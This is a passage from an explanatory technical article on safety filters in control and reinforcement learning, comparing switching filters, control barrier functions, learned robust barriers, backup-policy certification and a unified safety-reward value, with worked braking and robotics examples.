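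Suppose the car's driver wants to coast and the filter acts every half second. At 10 m/s, the filter allows coasting until the car is 18.9 m from the line, then brakes at full force. If no disturbance occurs, this braking leaves the car with more margin than the filter calculated. A car that starts at 18 m brakes fully for half a second, coasts for the next half second, and then brakes again. Roboticists call this rapid switching chattering.

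A control barrier function gives smoother interventions. It is a function of the state that is non-negative only at safe states, with a rule that limits how fast it may fall. With V as the barrier, the filter picks the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies

min over w of V(next state) ≥ β(V(x))

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. If β(r) = 0.8r, the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step. At 30 m from the line, V is 17.5, so the next value must be at least 14. Coasting could reduce it to 11.1, so the filter brakes gently, at 2.1 m/s², well before the switching filter would act.

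### A barrier learned against an adversary

Oh and colleagues prove that V is a valid barrier on the entire maximal robust safe set. The fallback control guarantees that V doesn't decrease, so from any safe state at least one control satisfies the condition, and the next state is safe too. The proof holds for nonlinear dynamics and any bounded disturbance. Many earlier robust barriers required a particular form of dynamics or covered only part of the safe set.

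To avoid needing the equations of motion at run time, they use the value of a state, control and disturbance together:

Q(x, u, w) = min{g(x), V(next state)}

Three neural networks learn from a simulator. One estimates Q, another outputs controls to raise Q, and the third takes each control as input and outputs a disturbance to lower Q. The disturbance network then trains further against controllers saved from many training runs. The filter uses this network's output instead of an exact search for the worst disturbance w.

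For a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright, the learned safe set nearly coincided with a grid solution. By the equations of motion, an upright pendulum can recover from an angular speed of about 3.0 radians per second under the worst disturbance. The analytically designed barrier in the comparison certifies only 1.0, because it assumes that the control is as weak everywhere as it is near the limit.

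The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons, and a run failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% of runs with the barrier filter, 38% with the switching filter and 16% with no filter. The switching filter also chattered so much that the robot often made little progress.

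The proof for the exact value doesn't carry over to the networks. For them, Oh and colleagues prove only that if the learned disturbance is locally the worst, a control that passes the filter's test with that disturbance also passes it for similar disturbance policies. They don't prove that the network's estimate of Q is right. The robot test also favoured the barrier filter, because the adversary was the same disturbance network that the filter used for its predictions. A newly trained adversary would be a harder test. Even 50 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

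### A guarantee that doesn't rest on the network

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) keeps the guarantee separate from the learned parts. The designer certifies a small base set around a resting or cruising state and a linear controller that keeps the system inside it. A neural network then learns a backup policy that brings the system into the base set as fast as possible without failing.

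At each step, the filter uses a known model to simulate this backup policy from the current state. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the base set within a fixed time, the current state is safe, because the controller could follow that path. This resembles the use of a terminal set in predictive control. The filter picks the control closest to the task controller's choice that keeps such a path available. It does this by solving a small quadratic programme, which forms the last layer of the task network, so the network can learn its task with the filter in place.

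Yun and colleagues prove that the resulting controller is safe whatever the task network has learned. A poorly trained backup policy makes the certified set smaller but not unsafe. On one cross-section of a three-variable vehicle problem, the learned backup with a long horizon covered 98.18% of the maximal safe set computed on a grid.

In their harder test, a simulated quadrotor with 10 state variables had to fly a vertical loop under a 3 m ceiling. The ideal loop reaches 3.5 m, so the quadrotor needed to flatten it. The table gives results from 10 training seeds with 1,000 runs each.

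| Method | Runs without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Switching to a backup controller | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Conventional barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large penalty for violations, no filter | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Small penalty for violations, no filter | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

The learned backup helps because it can recover from 69.3% of the tested states near the ceiling, compared with 35.5% for the hand-designed one. The large penalty was almost as safe as the certified methods and tracked the loop better than three of them, but it gives no guarantee.

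The proof requires a known model without disturbances. In the braking example, the method would certify a distance of 10 m, which is 2.5 m too short under the worst push. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. In exchange, the computation needed to simulate the backup and its sensitivity to the starting state grows with the cube of the number of state variables rather than exponentially. Each decision for the quadrotor took 0.62 milliseconds.

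### One value for safety and reward

A filter can make a task controller perform poorly if the controller was designed without accounting for it. When Yun and colleagues added their filter only after training, the quadrotor stayed safe but its tracking errors were 41–45% larger. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a single value that covers both safety and the task.

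Their equation caps the task value of each action at the action's safety value. Leaving out the random choice of next state, it reads

Q = (1 − γ)min{r, Kg} + γ min{r + Q_next, Q_safe}

Here r is the task reward, Q_next is the best worst-case joint value at the next state, and Q_safe is the discounted safety value of the current policy. The factor K scales the margin. With a large K, the cap for safe actions is too high to have any effect, and the equation reduces to the usual r + γQ_next. For an unsafe action, Q_safe should be strongly negative, so the action gets a low joint value however much reward it earns. The controller then picks the action with the best joint value, without a separate filter.

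Each half of the equation is a contraction if the other half stays fixed, but the two depend on each other. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value faster than the joint value. For finitely many states, they prove that the learned values converge to those of the best safe policy if the learned values come close enough to describing a safe policy, K is large enough and some further conditions hold. The proof doesn't guarantee that the system is safe during training.

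One condition is that unsafe actions get a negative safety value under some disturbance. The car at 12 m shows how this can fail, since its discounted value is +2.0 at γ = 0.9, and a larger K only makes that number more positive. The required K is also a difficulty:

K = (2 − γ)r_max/((1 − γ)δ)

where r_max is the highest reward and δ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy has at any safe state, before scaling. For γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.01, K must be at least 10,100. A car at rest exactly on the line is still safe but has a margin of 0, so no finite K satisfies the formula for the continuous braking problem.

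Rao and colleagues tested this on a small braking problem that they could solve exactly. A vehicle with bounded acceleration must stay between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at 1.2. The table shows how much discounted reward each method lost on average compared with the best safe policy.

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Best-looking action for the task, among the safe ones | 0.301 |
| Safe action closest to the task controller's choice | 0.301 |
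| Switching filter | 0.452 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 |

None of these methods violated the limits. The first two lose reward because their task values are computed as if the vehicle could cross the limit later. The joint value avoids this mistake, but it beat the simple filters only at the largest K. When the safe actions are already known, as they are here, ordinary value iteration restricted to those actions gives the best safe policy without any K.

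The version with neural networks controlled simulated walking robots and a balancing pendulum in 11 tasks while an adversary pushed on them. In seven tasks, its average safety cost over 1,500 test runs was 0.00. The highest average was 0.03, for a hopping robot, which is about 45 falls if each fall adds 1 to the cost and ends the run. The hopper's average return was 3,267, compared with 1,170 for a switching filter that had no measurable safety cost.

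The results are good for a difficult setting, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee. They also set K for each task to the largest value that caused no violations or instability, and they report that stronger pushes led to many violations with every method.

### What the game needs and what it leaves out

The worst-case game needs a margin that changes continuously as the system approaches failure. Distance to an obstacle works well, but there is no natural measure of how close a system is to leaking a password, so the controller would get no advance warning. The methods here also assume that the controller observes the full state.

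The disturbance must also be bounded, because under Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, the car would have no safe distance. If unknown friction enters the game as a disturbance, the controller can be overcautious, as with interval prediction, because the opponent may change the friction at every step.

The equation for V doesn't include the task. In the running example, a controller that only maximised V would ignore the goal and drive away from the obstacle forever, because the margin grows with distance. The bounded reward can supply the missing objective. The vehicle has only four state variables, so a designer could compute V on a grid and require every plan from the interval planner to end in states with V ≥ 0. With an allowance for grid error, this would rule out plans that end just before an unavoidable crash.
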